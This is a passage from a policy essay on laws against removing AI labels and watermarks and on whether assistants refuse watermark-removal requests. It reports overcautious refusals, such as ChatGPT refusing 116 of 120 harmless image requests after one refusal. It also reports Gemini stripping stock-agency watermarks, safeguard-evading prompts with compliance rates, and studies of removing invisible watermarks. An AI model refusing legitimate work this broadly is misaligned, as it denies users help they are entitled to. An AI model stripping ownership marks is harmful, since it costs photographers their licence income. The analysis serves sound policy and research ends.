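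The civil standard, "reasonable grounds to know", is more useful because an assistant can apply it to what it sees. A picture agency's name repeated across a preview is a reasonable ground for thinking that the user hasn't paid. A request to replace a photographer's name with the user's own, which is close to what BuzzFeed did, is also a reasonable ground for suspicion. A request to resize a file is not, even if resizing removes some metadata. In a doubtful case the assistant can ask who owns the picture. Some users will lie, and the photographer will lose out when they do, but an honest user can answer in a few seconds.

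The developer may also have information that isn't available in a single conversation. The court in *CoreLogic* accepted that familiarity with a pattern of conduct could amount to knowledge. If thousands of people ask an assistant to remove the same agency's logo from previews, the developer can find that pattern in its records even though each request looks ordinary. It could then write a specific rule for those previews instead of relying on the model's guess about each user's motives. It is less clear whether the developer would be legally responsible if it did nothing, because the court expressly left open a software developer's liability for what others do with its product.

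## New rules against removing AI labels: the EU, China and the United States

Copyright law rarely covers deleting a label that shows only that AI made a picture. Since 2024, lawmakers have written rules specifically for such labels. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark the output of their generative AI systems, and a code of practice from June 2026 sets out how they can do it. China has banned the malicious removal of AI labels since September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, and the legislature had rewritten much of it by the end of September. Three U.S. senators have proposed the COPIED Act, which would ban removal nationwide, but it has not become law.

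These texts deal mostly with adding marks. Their provisions on removal are short, and they take quite different approaches.

| | EU Code of Practice | China's labelling measures | California's Act | COPIED bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must not remove marks | Providers that sign, whose terms must extend the ban to users | Any organisation or individual | Large online platforms, from January 2027 | Anyone, with a stricter rule for large platforms |
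| Marks the removal ban covers | Metadata | Visible and hidden AI labels | Data about the AI system or camera, and digital signatures | Machine-readable information about origin and history |
| Tools for removal | Signatories must not supply or promote them | Prohibited if they serve malicious removal | No ban | No ban |
| State of mind | Intentional | Malicious | Knowing | Knowing, and in aid of an unfair or deceptive commercial practice (no such test for platforms) |
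| Exceptions | Good-faith processing, security audits and research, but none for tools | None listed | Personal information, and marks that don't follow a recognised standard | For platforms only, research into their own security |

None of the four contains a rule about when an AI model should refuse a request. The EU code and the COPIED bill come closest to having the effect of such a rule.

### The EU: a duty to mark and a code of practice

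Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to providers, broadly the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name. They must mark generated or manipulated audio, images, video and text in a way that software can read and detect. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A breach can bring penalties under Article 99, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

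Article 50(2) does not apply to a person who downloads a marked picture and removes the mark. Article 50(4) may still cover some of those people, because it requires organisations that use AI to disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public. A broadcaster that deleted the label from a deepfake would still have to tell its viewers that it was a deepfake.

The provisions on removal are in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), which six independent experts drafted and companies may choose to sign. The code uses "will" for measures that a signatory must take to comply, and "encouraged" for optional ones. It requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for most content. Plain text needs only a watermark, because it can't carry metadata, and very short text needs neither.

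The European Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations to the Act. That is hard to reconcile with Measure 1.2, "Non-removal of markings", since Article 50(2) doesn't mention removal. The most likely basis for the measure is the word "robust" in the Article, because a mark isn't very robust if the provider's own software deletes it on request. But a company that hasn't signed the code could reasonably argue that the Act only requires marks to be hard to remove.

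The first part of Measure 1.2 applies when a user supplies a file that already carries metadata marks and the signatory's own system turns it into something new. The signatory must keep those marks and not intentionally alter or remove them, as far as this is technically feasible and open standards make the marks recognisable. The code makes an exception for good-faith, legitimate processing that has to change or replace metadata to keep it accurate and working. The newspaper archivist with a broken Content Credential could probably rely on this exception. The code also exempts specific legitimate purposes such as security audits and research.

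The code encourages providers to store privacy-sensitive details in a separate field from the AI label, so a parent who wants to delete only a location should have less need for an exception.

The next clause requires signatories to prohibit users, in their terms, usage policy or documentation, from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks, with the same exceptions. Signatories aren't responsible if someone breaks this rule. A provider can close the account of a user who does, but it has no contract with a stranger who finds a marked picture online.

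This clause covers only metadata marks. It doesn't require signatories to forbid users from attacking an invisible watermark in a picture or paraphrasing Claude's prose until its text watermark disappears, though signatories may go further in their own terms. Although the code describes the watermark as the sturdier layer that backs up the metadata, leaving it out of the clause spares ordinary editing. A ban on weakening text watermarks would be difficult to write without also restricting translators and copy editors, whereas most people have little reason to delete a signed AI record on purpose.

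Companies that release AI systems under free and open-source licences have a lighter duty, which is to tell users in the documentation that keeping the marks is good practice. A stricter rule would conflict with licences that let people modify the software as they like. It would also achieve little, since anyone who can modify the software can often switch off the marking.

In the last promise, signatories agree not to supply, promote or advertise "tools whose purpose is to circumvent the machine-readable markings" that AI companies add for transparency. This covers watermarks as well as metadata. The promise is narrower than the DMCA's bans on tools, because it binds only signatories and its only test is the tool's purpose. It would cover a button marked "remove AI watermark" but not an assistant with many other uses.

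The code's research exception reflects the DMCA's trouble with research. It isn't confined to encryption or computer networks, and researchers don't have to seek permission first, as section 1201(g) required. But the promise about tools has no exception, so a signatory must allow an outside researcher to remove metadata for a study but may not offer a program designed for the purpose. Blind readers have had a similar problem with e-books since 2003. The problem is smaller under the code, because companies that haven't signed can still supply the program.

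### Testing a mark means trying to remove it

Measure 3.3 of the code requires every signatory's marks to survive ordinary processing, such as compression, screenshots, cropping and translation, as far as the technology allows. Detection must still work after a user makes a local change, such as blurring faces for privacy. Signatories must also assess how well the marks withstand deliberate attempts to remove them, alter them or copy them onto other content. They choose which attacks to consider, based on plausible threats to the kind of content involved.

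The code by Bontcheva and colleagues requires this testing before a system goes on sale and regularly afterwards. Signatories may bring in independent experts for red teaming, in which testers behave like attackers, and the code encourages them to organise or join similar exercises. So a provider can't comply unless somebody tries to remove its marks. An engineer with that job may well ask an AI model to write the test software. A model that refused every such request would obstruct work that the code requires, probably affecting small companies most, since large ones can keep a less restricted model for internal use.

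Independent testers are in a weaker position because the code doesn't oblige providers to admit them. The provider also makes the initial decision about whether a user's research is legitimate, much as SDMI did with Felten's team. If a signatory abused this power, the tester could at least cite the published exception, but might lose their account long before the dispute was settled.

### China: malicious removal and a route to unlabelled output

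China's measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and are available in English as AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Companies must put a hidden label in the metadata of generated files and, in some cases, must also add a visible or audible label. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them.

Article 10 prohibits organisations and individuals from maliciously deleting, altering, fabricating or concealing these labels, and from providing tools or services for others to do so. The ban on fabrication would cover propagandists who put AI labels on pictures of real events.

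This is the broadest of the removal rules, since it binds everyone and protects every kind of AI label. But the word "malicious" narrows both the rule and its ban on tools. Under Article 10, the supplier of a program that removes labels from film storyboards could argue that its customers' purpose is harmless, a defence that failed for 321 Studios under the DMCA. However, the measures don't define "malicious" and list no exceptions for research, repair or disabled readers. A researcher who publishes a removal method has to hope that officials will also consider the purpose harmless. Article 13 leaves punishment to other laws, so the measures alone don't specify the penalty if officials disagree.

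Article 9 gives people a lawful way to get content without a visible label. A user can ask the AI company for it, and the company may agree once its service agreement has made clear that the user is responsible for labelling. The company must keep the relevant logs for at least six months, and the hidden label stays in the file. A film-maker who needs a frame without a visible label can therefore ask for one instead of looking for a removal tool, and investigators have a record if the frame is later used as fake news. Specialist libraries in the United States similarly give blind readers an accessible copy instead of an unlocking program. The disadvantage is that the user has to trust the company, and anyone who can demand its records, with the information in the logs.

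Platforms must also check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell viewers if they find one. If the metadata is missing but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI. A post may therefore still carry a warning after someone strips the metadata.

Chinese enforcement has been heavy, but the published results contain little about label removal. In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against the misuse of AI, with faulty labelling among its first targets. 王 (2026) reported in *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* that regulators had taken down more than 14,000 AI products, including websites and apps, by July. The second phase concentrated on false information, impersonation, and violent or vulgar content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported more than 5.61 million deleted items and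 over 49,000 penalised accounts by early September.

Xinhua's examples include accounts that imitated public figures and websites with sexually explicit AI characters, but nobody punished for deleting a label or selling a tool to remove one. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports sanctions for labelling violations against the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, both of which have to add labels. So far, regulators seem to have pursued companies over their own labelling more than people who remove labels, although a missing label often looks the same whether it was removed or never added.

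### California: rules for AI companies and platforms

California's 2024 AI Transparency Act requires AI companies to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, but not text. The disclosure must record the company and system, the time, and a unique identifier, and as far as is technically feasible it must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". The act doesn't prohibit users from removing anything. Content Credentials alone may not meet the standard for permanence because, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out, C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that people can remove the metadata.

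AB 853, a 2025 amendment, moved the Act's start from January to August 2026. It also created new duties for large online platforms and websites that host AI models for download, starting in January 2027, and for makers of cameras and recorders, starting in January 2028. Two more amendments became law on 30 September 2026.

One of them, SB 1000, took effect at once. The Act used to cover only AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and now covers any that are publicly accessible in the state. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 also ended the duty to offer users an optional visible label. Minor changes, such as cropping, resizing, converting the format or adjusting colour, no longer trigger a disclosure, so brightening a genuine photograph with an AI tool won't add an AI mark to the file.

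California's nearest equivalent to a ban on removal tools concerns companies that license an AI system and switch off its marking. SB 1000, as reproduced by CalMatters (2026), gives the original provider 72 hours after discovering this to end the licence or send the licensee a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and must report what it did. If it doesn't comply, the provider must tell the state's attorney general. Providers don't have to monitor licensees, so the process starts only if a provider happens to find out. Most violations of the Act carry a $5,000 penalty, and for AI companies and platforms each day counts as a separate violation.

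The other amendment, AB 2713, revised the rule on removal by platforms. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), from 1 January 2027 a large platform may not, as far as technically feasible, knowingly strip a file's digital signature or data about the AI system or camera that produced it. The rule covers social networks, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users.

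California's rule doesn't require proof of a link to copyright infringement, which the photographers who sued CoreLogic couldn't show. That makes sense for AI labels, because the harm from removing them often has nothing to do with copyright. But the rule wouldn't have helped those photographers much, because it favours privacy over credit. It doesn't protect ordinary metadata that identifies a particular user, so a platform must keep the record that a camera took a picture but may delete the photographer's name.

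Disabled users also fared better under SB 1000 than under the DMCA. Until January 2029, the bill exempts AI systems designed primarily as assistive technology. An earlier version would have exempted only products built to stop people downloading or storing the output, which would have excluded, for example, somebody who wanted to keep a recording of their own synthetic voice. The legislature dropped that condition. Companies that falsely claim the exemption face a $50,000 penalty, and users do not have to prove a disability.

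The exemption still expires, as the Librarian's does. From 2029, the hidden disclosure must also state whether the system is primarily assistive technology. Strangers could then learn from the disclosure that a person who speaks with a synthetic voice has a disability.

### The COPIED Act: deception in place of infringement

Senators Cantwell, Blackburn and Heinrich introduced the Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media (COPIED) Act in April 2025. It would require the makers of AI and editing tools to let users attach provenance information and to make that information hard to remove.

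The main removal ban in the U.S. Congress' *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025) would prohibit knowingly removing, altering or disabling provenance information to further unfair or deceptive conduct in or affecting commerce. It resembles section 1202, but applies to deception instead of infringement. It would cover someone who removed the AI label from a picture of a nonexistent flat in order to rent it out, but not a designer who removed a label to make a storyboard.

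The bill's commerce requirement excludes many cases. Someone who removes the label from a fake picture of a flood and posts it as a prank, for example, may deceive a whole town without engaging in commerce. Only the owners of marked content can bring private suits under the bill, so people who believed the picture would depend on the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general to act. It's also unclear whether an invisible watermark counts as provenance information, because the bill defines watermarking separately and the removal ban doesn't mention it.

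Large platforms would face a much stricter rule. Whatever their reason, they couldn't remove or disable provenance information, or separate it from the content so that users can't see it. The only exception is research that is necessary, proportionate and limited to improving the platform's own security. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary describes the whole ban roughly as if it were this rule, which makes the bill sound harsher on ordinary people than its text is.

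This bill defines a platform as any website or app available in the United States with annual revenue of at least $50 million, or with at least 25 million monthly users for three months of the preceding year. The most popular AI assistants appear to qualify. If so, an assistant couldn't delete provenance information from a picture even for the person who took it. It would have to refuse a photographer protecting a source or an archivist replacing a damaged record, just as it would refuse a fraudster. The drafters probably had social networks in mind, which have few good reasons to strip these records. The rule would be too broad for editing assistants, as section 1201 was for toner cartridges, because it applies whether or not the removal causes harm.

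In other respects the bill avoids the DMCA's problems. It does not ban tools, and owners who sue can recover their actual losses but not a fixed sum for each violation, so a small developer would have less to fear from a threatening letter.

The Lobby News' *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025) lists the bill as introduced but passed by neither chamber. Blackburn also copied its main headings, including the one on prohibited acts, into a larger draft nicknamed the Trump America AI Act. That draft ran to nearly 300 pages and had not been formally introduced as of March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

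### Marking again instead of refusing

Suppose a user uploads an AI-generated picture and asks an assistant for a brighter copy without its Content Credentials. If the assistant's developer has signed the EU code, it has promised that its system won't intentionally remove such marks from files it transforms, unless an exception applies. The assistant could decline the whole request, but nothing in the code makes that preferable to brightening the picture, keeping the credentials and telling the user that they are still there.

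More substantial edits usually result in a new mark. Article 50(2) applies to content that an AI system manipulates as well as content it generates, and California requires a disclosure for anything beyond a minor modification. An assistant that repaints part of a picture and removes another company's label in the process may therefore have to add its own. Viewers would no longer learn which system made the original, but they could still find out that AI was involved. This protects them better than a refusal that leads the user to use a removal website.

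Marking a picture again after removing its label doesn't work in every case. California counts cropping as a minor change, so an assistant can cut a visible AI logo off the edge of a picture without having to add anything. Requests for code are harder. If a programmer asks for a script that deletes AI labels from a folder of pictures, the assistant never handles the pictures, so it can't mark them again.

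China's ban on tools could apply if the script is used to remove labels maliciously. Signatories to the EU code have promised not to make circumvention tools available. Neither text settles whether a company makes a tool available when its general-purpose assistant writes one for a single user.

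## Gemini and the stock-photo watermarks: what refusal by one assistant changes

In March 2025, before any of the new labelling rules applied, users found that a free Google model would remove a picture agency's watermark from a photograph on request. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined such requests, but anyone they refused could use Google's instead, which raises the question of what a refusal achieves.

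### What Gemini did

The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that could edit pictures from typed instructions. Google had just made it available free in every region through AI Studio, its site for developers. Reddit users posted the results, and TechCrunch reported on them. According to Android Central's *Looks like Gemini Flash 2.0 lets you remove watermarks from pictures*, the photographs came from Getty Images, Shutterstock and similar agencies.

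Gemini erased the lettering and filled in what it had covered. *Google's Newest AI Model Can Remove Watermarks from Photos* (Sherrer, 2025) reported that the model struggled with transparent marks and very large ones. When Tom's Hardware tried some of the same pictures, the model replied that it couldn't edit images directly (*Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is reportedly capable of removing watermarks*). People rarely post screenshots of failures, so the model was probably less reliable than it looked on Reddit.

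Gemini also added its own mark, a small blue diamond in the corner. The mark correctly indicated that AI had edited the picture, but a viewer might easily conclude that AI had made all of it, when it was a real photograph. The mark also didn't credit the photographer or the agency whose name Gemini had removed.

Google told TechCrunch that using its AI tools for copyright infringement violates its terms of service, and that it was monitoring the experimental release and listening to developers. Google thus placed responsibility on the user without saying whether the model should have declined.

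Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't produce pictures, so its refusal withheld only advice or code. GPT-4o is a better comparison with Gemini, but the news reports don't say how many times anyone asked it to remove a watermark, or from which pictures.

### The case for refusing

A model that turns an agency's marked preview into something close to the clean file is giving away what the agency sells.

Photographers had put up with watermark removal for years before Gemini. Digital Camera World's *AI could be stealing your photos in more ways than one* conceded that a healing brush in ordinary photo software takes off most marks, and that some programs are made only for removing them. It warned that more people would remove watermarks now that a job that once took some effort took seconds. It added that a watermark is useful even if a determined thief can remove it, because it reminds viewers that somebody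 owns the picture.

Refusal does very little harm to honest users here. Someone who has paid for a licence can usually download the unmarked file from the agency, so few people have a good reason to remove the watermark from a preview. The blind student whose handout has a logo printed across it has no unmarked file to download.

Some of the coverage overstated the law. Sherrer wrote that removing a watermark without the owner's permission is illegal in the United States except in rare cases, which leaves out section 1202's test of intent. Tom's Hardware made the more practical point that the cleaned picture is still under copyright, so anyone who uses it commercially risks a claim.

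The same article assumed that most people who want a watermark removed want the image for personal use. If so, agencies lose fewer sales than the number of removals suggests. A teenager who wants a picture for a school slide, for example, probably wouldn't have bought a licence.

Agencies could also make the marks harder to remove. *Beyond Invisibility* (2025) proposes placing the visible watermark over the part of a picture that software would have the most trouble reconstructing. This approach doesn't depend on assistants refusing, but it gives customers a less useful preview.

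### How often assistants refuse now

No published test appears to measure how often the main assistants refuse plain requests to remove a watermark, or whether they treat owners differently from thieves. The available measurements are narrower.

*The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2026) examines what happens after a refusal. On 14 November 2025, DeVilling opened 30 separate conversations with ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.1. Each began with a watermarked property photograph and a request to remove the white text so the picture was visible. ChatGPT refused, and then also refused to draw a new picture of the room, although it had sometimes suggested this in earlier trials.

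DeVilling next asked for four harmless pictures in each of the 30 conversations: a modern kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup. ChatGPT refused 116 of these 120 requests. In ten other conversations, which started without the photograph, it drew all 40 pictures. It would still write a short program in any of the conversations, so only image generation was affected. The longest blocked conversation ran for more than nine minutes with no sign of the effect wearing off. In 13 of the 30 blocked conversations, ChatGPT acknowledged that the new request was fine and that something earlier in the conversation was probably blocking it.

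These figures don't give a refusal rate for watermark removal. DeVilling used a single photograph and fixed wording, and chose the opening sequence because it reliably produced a refusal. The study also didn't test what ChatGPT would do if the user said they had taken the picture. But it shows that a user who is refused can lose much more than the edit they asked for. An estate agent who owned the photograph would have lost the use of the image generator until they thought to start a new conversation.

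ChatGPT has also removed Gemini's visible logo from several generated pictures for Make Tech Easier, which reported that it did a perfect job each time. Perhaps OpenAI draws a sensible distinction between an agency's name and an AI company's logo, or perhaps the model is inconsistent. The report is anecdotal and undated, so it can't show which explanation is right.

Refusals are less dependable when requests are designed to get past safeguards. Using such requests, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* that OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 complied with 95.7 per cent of attempts at copyright tampering and Google's Nano Banana Pro with 41.3 per cent. If ordinary requests follow the same pattern, Google's model now refuses more often than OpenAI's, the reverse of the situation in March 2025.

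Some researchers treat refusal as clearly right. *SAFER* (2025), a paper on training models to think about safety before they reply, includes an example in which a small Llama model is asked about removing watermarks from copyrighted images. The model cites a rule against illegal activity and quotes the part about violence and terrorism, then notes that the question explicitly involves neither. It refuses anyway because copyright infringement is possible. This reasoning resembles the photographers' failed argument in *CoreLogic*, and it would also lead the model to refuse a photographer who had lost the original file.

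### What the written policies cover

None of the three companies' main policy documents contains a general ban on removing provenance marks. Each covers part of the problem.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified in December 2024, was already in force when the Gemini story broke. It prohibits violating other people's intellectual property rights, which would cover many of the stock photographs. It also forbids users to deceive people by claiming that a human alone made something AI generated. That would cover someone who passed off a generated picture as a photograph they had taken, but not obviously someone who removed the AI label and made no claim at all. Google may allow exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, so it could permit research on watermarks.

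OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, have the most direct wording, but it applies only to Prompt-to-Voice, which lets business customers create a synthetic voice from a written description. These customers must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, must not intentionally remove or alter OpenAI's indicators of AI origin, and must hold their own users to the same rules. The section on images and video has no similar clause and concentrates on identifying people and reproducing their likeness. The difference may reflect how easily a voice on the telephone can deceive someone, though OpenAI doesn't explain it.

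Anthropic's *Usage Policy* doesn't mention watermarks. It prohibits infringing intellectual property, using fake personas to mislead audiences about where content came from, and submitting AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution. A student who handed in Claude's essay as their own would break the last rule whether or not they removed a watermark.

Anthropic's policy also bans using Claude to get round "the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Companies that sign the EU code must forbid their users to tamper with metadata marks. A Claude user who removed such a mark from another company's picture could therefore break Anthropic's policy by breaking that company's terms. Few users would work out that the policy prohibits this indirectly.

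Anthropic also has verified-access programmes, through which users in certain fields can apply for looser safeguards. The policy names one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, but none for people who test watermarks.

These documents are mainly rules for users. They allow a company to suspend an account, but they don't determine what a model does when someone uploads a picture. OpenAI and Anthropic have published separate documents on how their models should behave. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asked its models to respect creators' rights, and also to assume that users are entitled to supply the material they want transformed. These instructions conflict when the material is a watermarked preview. Anthropic lists intellectual property among many values to weigh in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It also asks Claude to imagine the whole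 range of people who might send a given message, and to consider how much its help adds to what is freely available.

That last consideration matters a good deal for watermarks, because so much help with removing them is freely available.

### What removal studies have found

Most of the research concerns invisible watermarks, which are the hardest kind to remove from a picture. The largest public test was "Erasing the Invisible", a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that drew 2,722 submissions from 298 teams, according to *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*. Contestants knew which watermarking methods they faced in only one of the two tracks. The organisers scored each entry on how many watermarks a detector could still find and how much the picture quality had dropped.

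*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team based mostly in Abu Dhabi won both tracks. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes the fifth-place entry. Two studies from autumn 2026 are closer to everyday conditions. *ProxyEraseAgent* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that plans its own attack on a single picture without access to the watermark's detector. *One Prompt Is Enough* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of putting watermarked pictures through commercial image editors from OpenAI and Google.

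| Study | What it tested | Result | Cost and picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamshad and colleagues | 300 pictures with unknown marking methods and 300 with known ones | The detector missed 95.7% of the marks in the first set and 96.3% in the second | Under two hours of training on one professional graphics card for one of the known methods, with little visible damage |
| *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* | 150 pictures with one known method | The detector missed all 150 | Little measured damage |
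| Yao and colleagues | 100 photographs, each marked by 11 different systems | 94.8% success | A success had to stay within a set limit on visible change |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,800 edits by six commercial models, with three marking methods | On average, 27% to 48% of the hidden message came out wrong, depending on the model (50% is no better than guessing) | A single edit per picture. Google's newer models stayed close to the original, while OpenAI's changed it more |

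The success rates are similar but measure different things. In the contest, a removal succeeded only if the detector missed the mark altogether, whereas Yao and colleagues counted a success if at least a tenth of the hidden message came out wrong. A detector could often still recognise a long message with nine-tenths of it intact, because such a close match is unlikely to happen by chance. Their 94.8 per cent therefore probably overstates how many pictures would pass as unmarked.

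The contestants could also check their work against the official leaderboard up to five times a day, an advantage most people lack. But Yao and colleagues managed without that feedback, so withholding a detector from the public is a weaker defence than it once was.

According to *DeMark* (2026), an earlier general-purpose attack called UnMarker takes up to five minutes per picture and noticeably reduces its quality. *DeMark* proposes a competing method, so it may emphasize UnMarker's faults. The delay is a minor obstacle for someone with one picture, but it matters more when removing watermarks from a whole archive.

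In tests by Yang and colleagues, commercial image editors damaged hidden messages about as much whether or not the request explicitly mentioned hidden information, because the model redraws the picture either way. A policy of refusing requests that mention watermarks would miss the requests that don't, and a policy broad enough to catch those would also stop people from restoring old photographs. Yang and colleagues didn't report a refusal rate. If a request failed repeatedly, they moved on to another picture.

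In the study, newer models from both companies reproduced the original picture more faithfully and damaged the watermarks less. With Google's Nano Banana 2, one of the three watermarking methods lost only about 12 per cent of its message. Developers may therefore protect watermarks better by making their image editors more faithful than by training them to recognise suspicious requests. However, neither of the 2026 studies tested SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google and OpenAI use. Android Authority found Content Credentials fairly easy to remove but said SynthID wasn't.

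General-purpose models can also beat specialised tools on quality. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) examined signals that artists hide in their pictures to stop AI from imitating them. Viewers consistently saw less noise in GPT-4o's pictures than in those from two purpose-built removal tools.

*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026), a study of watermark removal, acknowledges help from Claude, Perplexity and GitHub Copilot with scaffolding code, the routine framework around an experiment. This doesn't mean that an assistant devised the attack. But models that refused anything connected with watermark removal would have hindered published research, though probably only slightly.

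### The argument from substitutes

People whose requests Claude or ChatGPT refused in March 2025 had plenty of other options. Gizmodo's *Google's New AI Model Can Remove Watermarks From Images* pointed out that many apps could already remove an object from a photo and fill the gap. Adobe had been adding such features to its photo editors, and Apple had put one on the iPhone. Companies sell these features for removing strangers from holiday pictures, and people don't generally expect the apps to refuse.

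Later tools specifically targeted the marks on AI-generated content. OpenAI launched its video app Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with a visible watermark and Content Credentials on every video (OpenAI, *Launching Sora responsibly*, 2025). Within about a week, websites were offering to remove the visible mark. OpenAI's chatbot could have refused every request to remove it without affecting those websites. The app closed in April 2026.

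The following month, AI Minor News' *Erasing AI's 'Mark'* (2026) promoted a tool that supposedly removed both visible and invisible marks from the output of Google, OpenAI, Midjourney and Adobe. The article reads like an advertisement, so it is poor evidence that the tool works on invisible marks, but it suggests that people who want such a tool can find one.

In August 2026, Google let users turn off the visible mark on Gemini's pictures, videos and songs, except in countries where the law requires it, according to TechRadar. SynthID and the C2PA metadata remain, so software can still identify the picture. A designer who doesn't want the visible mark no longer needs a tool to remove it. An assistant that refused to crop out the old diamond would be protecting a mark that Google now treats as optional.

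One reading is that refusal is futile. The user loses a minute, finds another tool and ends up with the same picture, while honest users put up with refusals and, in DeVilling's test, a broken image generator. The support for this reading comes mostly from visible marks, which free tools remove well and without any skill from the user.

The other reading is that even a minute's delay matters. Klyman and DiResta's point about the friction watermarks create would then apply to refusals too. Many people who ask an assistant to clean up a preview presumably haven't planned a theft and just have the picture and an assistant open. After a refusal, some will look for a removal website, but others will choose a free picture or leave the watermark in place, since people often abandon small tasks over minor obstacles.

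The argument that refusal is futile also has a weakness when companies use it. Google could have pointed to the photo editors, and OpenAI could then have pointed to Google. If every developer reasons this way, each adds another tool for the others to cite. One company's refusal may change little, but combined refusals by the few assistants that most people use could change a good deal more. People could still use ordinary photo editors, which limits what even combined refusals could achieve.

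Refusal is likely to protect ownership marks better than marks that disclose AI, even though a successful deception may do far more harm than an unpaid licence fee. A picture agency loses money through many small uses by people who aren't trying very hard, so an obstacle that stops a third of them is worth having. But only one person needs to remove the label from a fake photograph of a disaster, and that person may be determined enough to try several tools.

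Refusing to build a reliable remover for invisible watermarks has more effect than refusing to paint out a logo, which a phone can do, because the contest teams needed specialist knowledge for that work. But it is also more likely to hinder a researcher or an engineer testing an employer's watermarks.

### Evidence that would decide between the readings

Nobody seems to have measured what people do after an assistant refuses to remove a watermark, though it wouldn't be very difficult. Researchers could ask several hundred ordinary people to make a poster, starting from a stock agency's watermarked preview. One group's assistant would remove the watermark, a second group's would refuse, and a third group's would refuse but offer links to the licence page and some free alternatives. Refusal would look futile if nearly everyone in the second group had a clean copy of the same picture ten minutes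 later, and worthwhile if a sizeable share had paid for the picture or chosen another. The third group would show whether offering the links works better than refusing alone.

Volunteers in a study may behave better than people at home, so the agencies' own records would be a useful check. Agencies look online for unlicensed copies of their pictures, and they could count how many of those copies are previews with the watermark removed. They could then see whether the number rose after March 2025 or fell when a popular model began to refuse. Other editing tools were improving over the same period, so a rise would be hard to attribute to one model, and a sudden fall after one company changed its policy would be more informative.

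Developers could also answer part of this question from their records, which would show how many refused users rephrase the request, say they own the picture, or give up. The records wouldn't show who went to another website. Publishing even these partial figures would help, because companies now decide whether to refuse without any public evidence of what refusal does.

*Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) sets out a test of how well eight kinds of invisible watermark survive ordinary edits by five AI editors, where the edits aren't meant to remove the mark. A developer could run the same test on its own editor and compare the marks lost in ordinary use with those lost when users openly ask for removal. If ordinary editing causes most of the losses, refusing the open requests will save few marks, and the developer would do better to change the editor.

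## Claude's text watermark and the tools built to remove it

An AI image editor can make small changes to a picture and leave most of its invisible watermark intact, but editing prose changes the words that carry the mark. This caused a public argument in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark their text. Keverenge (2026) reported on 11 August in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* that the marks would apply worldwide, although Anthropic was adding them to comply with the EU's AI Act. Some subscribers cancelled, and within days developers had released tools to remove the mark.

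Those tools came out before Claude produced any marked text, so nobody who downloaded one in August could have tried it on such text. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* gave 2 August as the start of the marking, but that was the date after which new models had to have it. The first models to carry it were Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to TechSpot, and Anthropic released them on 1 September.

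### How the mark gets into the text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" could come next, and normally a random number determines which. With watermarking, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. This doesn't make Claude favour "grey" overall, because the key points to different words in different places. But anyone who holds the key can check whether the word choices in a passage match it more often than chance would explain. The watermark adds no hidden characters and contains no information about the user.

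Anthropic adapted the method from SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, has used on Gemini's text since that year. Google tested it on about 20 million Gemini responses and found no statistically significant drop in users' ratings, though thumbs-up ratings can't measure what a novelist cares about. 404 Media disputed that two words are ever "equally good" and accused Anthropic of carelessness about writing. But a model without a watermark also picks between "overcast" and "grey" at random, so the objection is really to letting a model write at all.

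The watermark depends on choices between words, and some text leaves few. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Code usually has to be exact, so it carries less of the watermark than ordinary prose, and mostly in places such as comments. When Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of a human draft, nearly all the words are still the author's, and there may be too few corrections for the watermark to be detectable. A translation by Claude carries the full watermark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation.

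### Counting marked words

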